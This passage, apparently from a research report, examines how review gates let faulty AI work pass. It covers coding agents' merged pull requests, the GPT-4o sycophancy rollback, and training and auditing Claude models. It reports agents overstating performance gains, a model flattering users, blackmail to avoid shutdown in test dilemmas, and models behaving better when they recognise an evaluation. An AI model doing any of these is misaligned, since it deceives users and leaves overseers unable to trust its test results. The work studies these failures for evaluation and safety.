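The size of a change matters somewhat more. Farrag cites two 2026 studies in which projects merged larger agent changes less often. One of them found this for every agent it examined. In Yoshioka and colleagues' data, size and commits were the most important group of factors for GitHub Copilot, but not for OpenAI's Codex or for Devin, another coding agent. Reviewers may distrust large changes, or they may find more in them to object to.

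Each additional reviewer comment is associated with 2.7% higher odds of merging for human pull requests but 2.8% lower odds for agent pull requests. Yoshioka and colleagues suggest that a long discussion of an agent's change reflects how much correction it needs.

### Reasons for merging and refusing

A statistical model can't show why a maintainer rejected a pull request. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) therefore read 717 agent pull requests by hand. All came from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Two people classified each pull request independently.

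Of the 353 refused changes, 126 (36%) showed a clear technical failure, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 110 (31%) were refused for workflow reasons: someone had already made the same change, the pull request had gone stale, or it was only a trial. The remaining 117 (33%) had no visible reason for refusal, often because a maintainer had closed the pull request without comment.

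A proposer that learned from these verdicts would learn slowly, because at least 31% of the refusals were unrelated to the quality of the change, and a silent refusal doesn't show what to improve. This noise also makes it harder to learn what merely pleases a reviewer, so it protects against the effect described in claim (c).

Of the 364 merged changes, 288 (79%) had no visible round of feedback or correction. In 28 cases a reviewer gave feedback and the agent revised its work, and in another 28 a reviewer added commits before merging. When reviewers stepped in, they commonly dealt with missing tests, the configuration of automatic checks or the project's conventions, and less with what the code did. This focus matches what Mäntylä and Lassenius found in 2009.

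Of the 167 merged changes by Codex, 165 went in without visible feedback, compared with 11 of 49 by Copilot. Peralta and colleagues think this difference reflects the projects at least as much as the agents, because some projects review changes more strictly than others.

A reviewer may have read a change that was merged without feedback, since a good reviewer has nothing to say about a change that is small and correct. People's changes often get no feedback either. A study that Farrag cites found that the median pull request had no comments on specific lines of code, whether a person or an agent had written it.

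Before sampling, Peralta and colleagues excluded 1,249 pull requests on which no person had commented. Subtracting their totals gives 595 merges among these, or 9% of all 6,774 merged agent changes in the popular projects.

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, looked at AIDev pull requests with review comments but no formal approval or refusal. Projects merged 68% of the 1,176 pull requests that only people had commented on, and 45% of the 281 that only automatic review tools had commented on. The tools never formally approved a change themselves, and the 127 pull requests merged in the second group had no comments from a human reviewer.

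Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that human involvement substantially improves the outcome. The comparison doesn't establish that, because maintainers may choose to comment on changes they already find promising. A higher merge rate also isn't a better outcome if the extra merged changes turn out to be bad.

### Not looking and not seeing

A reviewer can approve a bad change because it looks good or because they didn't examine it. METR's refusals, Epoch's grades and the planted bugs all concern what an attentive reviewer can detect from the material at hand. The silent merges and self-merges concern whether anyone examined the change, although they don't prove that nobody did.

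Inattention is a bigger problem when an agent asks for permission at every step, such as before running a command or deleting a file. After approving a long series of harmless requests, a user may start to approve new ones without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. The share of requests that users approve is nearly useless for detecting this problem, even though it is the obvious statistic to watch.

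Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and two users each refuse 90% of the harmful requests they read and none of the harmless ones. The first user reads every request and approves 99.1% of them, including 10% of the harmful ones. The second reads one request in ten, approves the rest unread, and so approves 99.9% of all requests, including 91% of the harmful ones. Their logs look almost identical. Planting ten requests known to be harmful would distinguish the two users, since the first would refuse about nine and the second about one.

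Inattentive review lets in a lot of bad work, but unlike a preference for appearance, it does little to train the proposer to look good. In the earlier example, the gate passes presentable changes slightly more often than good ones. If its reviewer reads only one change in five, chosen at random, and approves the rest, the pass rate rises from 95% to 99% for presentable changes, from 85% to 97% for good ones and from 5% to 81% for visibly bad ones. Only about 11% of the changes kept in the first round are then good, compared with 39% when the reviewer reads everything. But the preference for presentable changes nearly disappears. After ten rounds, they outnumber good ones by about 1.2 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 when the reviewer reads everything.

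This holds only if the reviewer skips changes at random. Reviewers are more likely to skip a change with a tidy summary, passing tests and a familiar author, and to read closely when something looks wrong. Polished changes then get less scrutiny, so the reviewer's lack of time strengthens selection for changes that look good.

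## What happens to approved changes afterwards

Reviewers judge a change before anyone depends on it. Once it is in use, its faults can show up as crashes, complaints or wrong results, and someone has to repair them. If reviewers approve changes mainly because they look good, approved changes should need more repair later.

Most studies of what happens to approved changes compare agents' merged changes with people's. They can show that approval is a less reliable sign of quality for agents' work than for people's, but not that it is reliable for either, because reviewers may miss the same faults in both.

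### Follow-up fixes

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged pull requests from the AIDev collection for 30 days. They first looked for later pull requests that were labelled "fix" and edited at least one of the same files. These followed 22.9% of the agents' changes, but most did not repair anything the first change had broken. Two researchers checked a sample of 50 pairs by hand, and an AI judge checked the rest. Counting only the pull requests that did repair such damage lowered the figure to 4.5%. A researcher rechecked 60 of the judge's positive verdicts and found 54 correct.

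Over the same period, 74 of 2,012 agent changes (3.7%) needed a confirmed fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 human changes (2.3%). Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The difference is therefore probably real but small in absolute terms, at about 13 extra fixes per thousand merged changes.

Both rates are minimums because the method misses faults that take more than a month to surface, and repairs in other files or in pull requests with a different label. Half of the fixes found within 30 days came in the first week.

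The same agent that wrote the faulty change opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes, while people opened 89% of the fixes to human changes. The same agent may fix the change quickly, but if it got a requirement wrong the first time, it may get it wrong again.

### How long agent code lasts, and why people change it

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 individual lines of code that agents and people had added to 215 projects through 2,794 merged pull requests. By the end of 2025, later commits had altered or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the people's, with each pull request weighted equally. The hazard ratio was 0.83, so at any given moment an agent's line was 17% less likely to be altered or deleted than a person's line in the same project.

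When each line is weighted equally instead, the difference is no longer statistically clear (0.91, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20), because a few huge pull requests dominate the result. One of them contains about 42% of all Devin's lines.

Code can last because it works, because nobody uses it, or because nobody has found its faults. Rahman and colleagues reasoned that if agent code lasted only because its faults surfaced late, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the commits that eventually change it than of those that change human code. They found little sign of this, as the shares were 35.6% for agent code and 32.5% for human code, a difference that could be due to chance. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite the study for a finding that changes to agent code, unlike changes to human code, are more often corrections than adaptations to new surroundings. In the current version of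 the study by Rahman and colleagues, corrections clearly outnumber adaptations for both.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. People and agents changed agent-written code at about the same overall rate as human-written code, but they made corrective changes to agent-written code at a 46% higher rate.

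*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) repeated several such studies on its own data to find out why they disagree. The result on corrections depended on how the commits were sorted. Agent code had a 32% lower rate of corrective changes than human code when the sorting relied mainly on keywords, and a 37% higher rate when language models did the sorting. Neither difference was statistically clear.

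Keywords are an unreliable way to identify bug fixes because programmers use the word "fix" loosely. For example, one commit that began with "fix:" only restyled some code. The team labelled 618 commits by hand and used the labels to correct for the language models' mistakes. After this correction, bug fixes made up about 24% of the commits that changed code, whether the code came from people, Devin or agents that work under closer supervision.

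This doesn't refute Xia and Miller. Their sorting method agreed almost perfectly with a person's labels on 100 commits, much better than the keyword rules in Rahman and colleagues' second study did. They also covered a later period and identified agents by signatures in commits, which gave them a different set of agents from the one in AIDev.

The 24% is also consistent with the extra follow-up fixes. Thirteen extra fixes per thousand changes would amount to about 20 among the 1,470 agent pull requests that Rahman's team followed. About 2,070 later commits changed that code, so 20 more bug fixes would raise the share of bug fixes among those commits by only about one percentage point, too little to detect in this sample.

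The statistical method matters even more for Devin. Of 22 analyses comparing Devin's code with human code across projects, 15 showed that Devin's code changed sooner when every line was treated as independent. But lines in one project often change together in a single commit, and only 3 analyses still showed a difference after accounting for this. Comparisons within projects showed no difference, but only 31 projects had both kinds of code, so these comparisons could have missed a difference smaller than threefold.

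Rahman and colleagues also report that people made 87.7% of the commits that later changed agent code. These commits include new features and tidying, whereas the 69.6% in *Who Finishes the Job?* covers only confirmed fixes. When Devin changed its own code, it usually did so within days. In 14 of 20 such cases, the commit continued the original job or did the next one in a series. Some apparent repairs by agents may therefore be work that a person would have finished before merging.

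### Does more review mean less repair?

If reviewers catch faults, projects that review more should have less to repair. Xia and Miller found that the maintenance burden of a project's agent code was, on average, about 6% higher for every additional ten percentage points of changes merged without review. The missing reviews may not be the cause, since projects that skip reviews may also have other weaknesses.

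The results are less clear when individual changes are compared. Across all projects, agents' changes that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. But Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that within a project, a change with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds.

The likely reason is that hard changes attract more discussion, take more attempts and are still more likely to end up with a fault. Neither comparison shows how many faults the same changes would have had with less review.

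### Outright reverts

In a revert-and-approve loop, the strongest sign that an approval was a mistake is that someone later undoes the change. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) looked for reverts in the 90 days after each merge. For each pull request, it took the file that the pull request had changed most and searched the messages of later commits to that file for signs of a revert.

| Who wrote the change | Merged changes | Reverted within 90 days |
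|---|---|---|
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differ clearly from people, and in opposite directions. These figures don't support a general claim that maintainers regret approving agents' work.

This method is rough because it can count the revert of someone else's change to the same file, and it misses faulty changes that people rewrite instead of reverting. Files that many people edit will also have more reverts, regardless of who wrote the change being studied.

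Codex's low rate could also partly reflect the projects where it was used. Kraishan drew the human changes from 810 projects that also had agent changes, but only 9,750 of the agent pull requests came from those projects. At least 8,000 of the Codex changes in the table must therefore come from projects with no human changes in the sample.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared coding agents' individual commits with human commits in the same projects. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits. For two other agents, the agent and human rates were 0.17% and 0.90% (Aider) and 1.38% and 1.03% (OpenHands). These rates are roughly a tenth of Kraishan's or less. A revert rate therefore means little without its definition, and only comparisons within one study are useful.

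### How poor detection lowers the revert rate

A revert requires a fault and someone who notices it. If people revert only faulty changes,

revert rate = share of changes that are faulty × chance that someone finds the fault and reverts the change.

Suppose two projects each merge 1,000 changes. The first merges 20 faulty ones, and its users and developers find half of them. The second merges 200 faulty ones, and its users and developers find one in twenty. Each project reverts the 10 faulty changes found, so both have a revert rate of 1%, but 10 faulty changes remain in the first project's code and 190 in the second's.

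A loop that selects for good-looking changes could even lower its revert rate without improving its software, because people would notice fewer of the faults. Suppose people in the second project had once found one fault in five and so reverted 40 changes, or 4%. If the proposer then learned to make faults harder to notice, the revert rate could fall to 1% even though the number of faults stayed the same.

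The same problem affects follow-up fixes and corrective commits, since people repair only the faults they find. It can also make agents look worse, because maintainers who distrust them may examine their code more closely after merging and so find more of its faults. Counting reverts can also overstate faults, since projects sometimes withdraw sound features because their plans have changed.

Khosravani and Mockus tried to trace faults to their source by checking, for each bug fix by a person, who had made the previous change to the same file. Claude Code had made that change only a third as often as expected from its share of all commits, and the other two agents had also made it less often than expected. But this method leaves out bug fixes by agents. If agents mostly repair their own faults, as they did in *Who Finishes the Job?*, it will miss many of the faults they introduced.

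### Different jobs

Agents and people also do different work. A three-line bug fix may never need another edit, while people are more likely to extend a new feature. Even for a single agent, the mix of work depends on where researchers look. Khosravani and Mockus found that new features made up 45% of Devin's pull requests but only 21% of the commits it made directly, among those whose titles stated a type. Bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the direct commits.

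*Will It Survive?* partly allowed for this by comparing changes of the same type within the same project. Agents' lines still lasted slightly longer, with a hazard ratio of 0.87. But people may give agents the easier jobs, and types such as "fix" and "feature" don't show how hard a job was.

The human group isn't purely human, either. When Rahman's team examined 200 supposedly human pull requests, an estimated 5.5% showed signs that an AI tool had written the code or the description. Any AI help that left no trace would raise that share.

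### Testing approved changes again

Researchers can examine merged code themselves instead of relying on users to notice faults. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) did this in *Beyond Bug Fixes* for 1,210 merged bug fixes that agents had written for Python projects. They scanned each project just before and just after the merge with SonarQube, which checks code for known kinds of problems.

About 16% of the fixes (190) introduced at least one new problem. The share ranged from 13% for Codex to 53% for Claude Code, but Claude Code had only 15 fixes in the sample. Allowing for the size of the changes removed most of the differences between agents. Of the 1,190 new problems, 1,059 were code smells, such as repeated text or overcomplicated functions, which make code harder to maintain. Only 48 were bugs, but SonarQube rated 41 of them at its highest severity. In 23 cases the code called a function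 with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a Python program.

Cynthia and colleagues conclude that a merge is not a reliable sign of code quality. Their data show that some problems get merged, which is claim (a). The data can't show how strongly a merge indicates quality, because the sample contains no rejected fixes to compare with. It also contains no human fixes, so agents may be no worse than people in this respect. Some of the warnings may be harmless.

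Claims about speed are easier to test, because the old and new versions can run side by side. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,262 changes in which agents had tried to make software faster or less wasteful. Only 11% included a performance test or benchmark, and projects were no more likely to accept changes that came with a test of any kind than changes that came without one.

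In one case, Devin reported cutting a calculation in the scheduling software Cal.com from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. It added a test with a time limit, and a maintainer suggested a stricter one. The project merged the change 1.1 hours after Devin submitted it, and nobody reported repeating the before-and-after measurement. The test can catch some slow results, but it doesn't confirm the 85-fold improvement.

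Qi, Li and colleagues then re-ran 30 merged changes 12 times at each of three workload sizes. By their standard, 18 delivered the promised improvement. Another 3 improved by less than claimed, and the other 9 showed no significant gain or made things worse. In 14 of the 30, the new code also behaved differently from the old code on inputs the tests did not cover.

This is one of the few direct measurements of false passes among changes that real projects kept. If the 9 changes without a significant gain count as false passes, the share is 30%. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%, and some of the 9 may have had gains too small to detect. The sample also included only merged changes that altered a test, which may not be typical.

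They also re-ran 23 rejected changes and reproduced only 6 of the claimed improvements. This doesn't show that maintainers had picked the better changes, because the result is not comparable with the one for approved changes. The rejected changes got only three runs per version, mostly on workloads that an AI agent had invented for the purpose.

When a change meant to speed up software has no effect, the project's history shows little sign of the failure. The software still gives the right answers, so nobody has a reason to fix or revert the change. Studies that judge changes by whether they needed later repair would count most of these as successes.

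### Early and late rounds

Testing claim (b), that the share of false passes grows, requires comparing early and late rounds of the same loop, which none of these studies does. They follow projects in which many people and several agents work at once, and they mostly pool changes from the whole period.

The nearest evidence is Xia and Miller's finding that, within a project, a higher share of agent code in one month went with a higher rate of corrective work in the next, including work by people. This would happen if agents' changes were getting worse, but also if their quality stayed the same and they needed repair more often than people's changes. Suppose 4% of agents' changes and 2% of people's need repair. If agents go from making 10% of the changes to making half, the overall share that needs repair rises from 2.2% to 3%, although neither group's repair rate has changed.

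In *Will It Survive?*, however, Devin's lines lasted clearly longer than people's among pull requests merged after mid-May 2025, with a hazard ratio of 0.61. Over the whole dataset, Devin's lines changed about as soon as people's. The later result is based on only 133 of Devin's pull requests, and lasting longer doesn't prove that the code was better.

Counting repairs in a single loop's log would not settle the matter either, unless every change had the same time to fail. People may have had months to find faults in a change from the first week, but only days for one from the last week. Later changes would then seem to need less repair even if they were worse. Re-testing a random sample of accepted changes from each stage, as Qi, Li and colleagues did for speed-ups, would avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone having noticed a fault.

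## Release and rollback of whole models

AI companies run the same loop on whole models. They train a candidate, evaluate it, and either release it or send it back for more training. If a released model fails, they can restore the previous version. Here the proposer is the training process, and the gate is the company's tests and the staff who weigh the results.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

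On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came about and why it passed review.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which rate each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

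The candidate then went through the usual review. It generally did well on offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who tried the model by hand reported that it "felt" slightly off. They could not point to a bad score because no release test measured sycophancy, a risk staff had been discussing for some time. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than these impressions and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

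OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and watched early usage over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy. So OpenAI had written down that its models should not be sycophantic, but had no release test for it.

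### Approval in training and approval at the gate

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that training had just started to reward. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. If it did here, training would have made the model more agreeable, and this would have appeared as an improvement in the A/B test.

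Suppose that one candidate in ten is far too agreeable, and that the A/B test passes 90% of those but only 60% of the others. Among the models that pass, 14% are too agreeable, so a pass is a slightly bad sign. Suppose also that staff testers feel uneasy about 60% of the over-agreeable models and 20% of the others. If they are uneasy about a model that has passed, the chance that it is too agreeable rises to 33%. In this example, the testers' vague unease is more informative than the A/B test. Giving the new model to more users would only measure their preference more precisely.

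*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. A rating records what a user thought of one answer at the time, but not whether a month of such answers helped the user.

The case clearly illustrates claim (a), that false passes get through. It also fits claim (c), that the proposer learns from approval to produce them, but doesn't establish it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison with a model trained without the new signal. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback and found changes that could explain the flattery. That doesn't settle the cause either, since OpenAI had changed the prompt to reduce the flattery.

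One bad update is not evidence for claim (b), that the share of false passes grows. But a rollback undoes only the latest update. If earlier updates had each made GPT-4o slightly more agreeable, the restored version would still have been more agreeable than the original.

OpenAI also changed its approval process. Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of the problem is an impression. The company promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and consider letting volunteers try some updates before release.

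These changes address the failure, but OpenAI does not report how often its testers were uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. In the example above, blocking every model the testers disliked would stop 60% of the over-agreeable models and 20% of the others.

### Training on cases like the test

When a model fails a test, its developer can train it on similar cases until it passes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared this training with less direct methods. They tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an unethical act would serve the model's goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

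The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

The best method used a different kind of example, called "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to follow its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. This data did as well on the test as the larger set of dilemmas, with one twenty-eighth as much text. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, so the advice format alone had little effect.

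In a broader automated audit, training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour, whereas the model trained on difficult advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like dilemmas risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. One would expect this from MacDermott's argument against training on a test. The reasons included in the advice data don't explain the difference on their own, since the larger set of dilemmas included reasons too. The advice data probably also helped because it was so unlike the test that the model could not improve just by learning how to act in the test's scenarios.

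Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on the test-like dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone on the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Opus 4.5 is also larger and differs in other ways, so this comparison is less controlled than the experiment.

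In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that any of this would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged that.

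Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he judged that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both views can be right, because the May experiments found methods that carried over to particular audits, mostly in small and medium-sized models. That doesn't mean a developer's training usually carries over to untested situations.

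### Choosing between versions

Developers also use audits during training. Anthropic first did this with the Claude 4 family. A critic of the Claude Opus 4 system card, the company's published report on its tests of the model, objected that Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of the model and used the results to guide further training. If a developer trains a model until it passes most of the tests, the released model will pass them whether or not it is aligned.

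An Anthropic researcher replied that the assessment was never meant to prove the model safe, and that a safety case for Opus 4 would rest mainly on its limited capabilities. This is a fair answer for a weak model, but it becomes less convincing as models become more capable.

Choosing the best of several snapshots also introduces the winner's curse. If ten snapshots each misbehave in 2% of situations, and an audit tests each of them in 500, the best will typically show a rate of about 1% by chance. Auditing that snapshot again in new situations would correct this error, but would not correct for kinds of misbehavior the audit fails to detect.

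Chen and colleagues, whose automated researchers reduced faults in small models, used different tests to choose a method and to audit it. After the agents had raised the visible score, the team used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further. They then audited that method with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They selected nothing on the Petri results, so the winner's curse did not affect those results. Models trained with the methods did better than untrained models on almost every fault, including when the models were larger. But Anthropic's summary of the study cautions that Petri is only a proxy for misalignment in real use, and that the team did not test whether the gains survive extensive training on other tasks.

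Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense to train directly against a narrow problem, such as one known trick for getting around a model's refusals. They would not train directly against the blackmail test, because they use it as a sign of a broader failure.

A test can influence training even when it is kept out of the training data. Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets by their results on the dilemmas, so the dilemmas influenced which data they preferred, even when the data contained no similar cases. The fall from 22% to 1% is far too large to be luck, and the separate audit supports it. But if a developer keeps revising the training until a reserved test comes out well, the test gradually becomes part of the loop.

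### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell an evaluation from real use may behave differently in each. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 seemed to largely distinguish the two. The model also mentioned more often than earlier models did that it was being tested. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

The figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 are higher. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, with fewer restrictions. For each audit transcript, an investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect its actions. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means the evidence connects this awareness to a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts,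 compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, or even in which direction. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks the consequences are not real. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it is being tested. If it did, recognising tests would do no harm.

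In the worst case, the model never misbehaves in a test it recognises, and real use never looks like a test. If it recognises a share r of the test cases and misbehaves at a rate m otherwise, then

measured rate = (1 − r) × m.

With r at 90%, a measured rate of 1% means a real rate of 10%. Finding no misbehaviour in 1,000 cases would normally put the true rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But if the model recognised 900 of those cases, only the other 100 count, and the limit rises to about 3%.

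In one outside test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation in over 80% of the transcripts and almost never misbehaved, but misbehaviour returned when the tester removed that awareness. Anthropic had trained the model on dilemmas resembling the company's own blackmail test, so the model may have learned to behave well mainly in such scenarios.

Selecting models by their audit results could favour those that behave well only when they recognise a test, just as Ofria's check favoured organisms that stopped copying themselves under test. No published comparison shows that selection caused the rise from 32% to 43%. More capable models may instead be better at recognising artificial situations.

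Researchers can investigate how much a model's behaviour depends on recognising a test by suppressing its internal representations of being evaluated. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on this method. If a model behaves worse when these representations are suppressed, its good results may have depended on recognising the test, although the suppression can also disturb the model in other ways. Lindsey expects such methods to become more important, because reading a model's answers and written reasoning may reveal less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

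### Better audits and a higher estimate of risk

In April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model it had released, while disclosing errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model so far on the automated audit. Yet in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of greater uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

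These judgements are compatible, because a model that behaves better on average can still pose more risk if it is more capable and people give it more freedom. But rising audit scores had not prevented the surprise. As with GPT-4o, the company learned of an important problem from what its models did outside the tests meant to catch it.

Developers have to combine all this evidence into one decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic does so by overall impression, and he asks what score on the biological tests would have crossed the next threshold. He still thinks the method usually leads to good decisions, and he tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low.

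His complaint is compatible with the lesson OpenAI drew, which was to trust impressions more. OpenAI now lets a bad impression block a model whose scores are good. Using a good impression to approve a model whose scores have worsened is riskier, because people who have spent months on a release have reasons to find the evidence reassuring.

### Calibrating the gate with planted faults

We can't judge how reliable a pass is without knowing how often faulty models pass. One proposal is to measure this rate directly with a method from software testing, where programmers insert bugs to see whether their tests detect them.

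1. Researchers train several copies of a model to have a known fault, such as sycophancy, at different strengths. One copy might show it in 5% of conversations and another in 50%.
2. They run the normal evaluation on each copy.
3. They plot how often the evaluation detects the fault against how strong the fault is, and repeat this for other faults.

The result is an estimate of f, the chance that a bad candidate passes, for each kind and strength of fault. Suppose one candidate in ten has a serious fault and the evaluation never rejects a sound one. If the evaluation catches 60% of the faulty candidates, about 4% of the models that pass are faulty. If it catches 99%, only about 0.1% are. Without calibration, a developer who sees a model pass can't tell which case applies.

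OpenAI can check a new sycophancy test against the version of GPT-4o that it withdrew. A test that could not distinguish that version from the one before it would be of little use. But this is only one extreme example, so the check cannot measure how well a test detects milder cases.

Calibration is expensive because each data point requires training and evaluating another model. Even if an evaluation caught all of 20 planted faults, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate for similar faults would be about 14%. People also have to agree on what counts as a fault, which is easy for a wrong answer but harder for excessive warmth.

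The planted faults must also resemble the natural ones. Researchers can plant only faults they have thought of, and before April 2025 OpenAI had not made sycophancy a release test. A fault deliberately trained into a model may be cruder, and so easier to find, than one that develops during ordinary training. Researchers have also planted faults that appear only in particular circumstances and that survived ordinary safety training. An evaluation that never creates those circumstances will miss them.

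Unlike a program with an inserted bug, a model might react to being tested. Calibrating an evaluation on models that don't recognise it could therefore overstate how well it works on models that do. Researchers could check for this by planting the same fault in models that differ in how often they recognise tests. They could also compare the results with those of other methods, such as examining the model's internal activity, which would help as long as the methods don't all miss the same faults.
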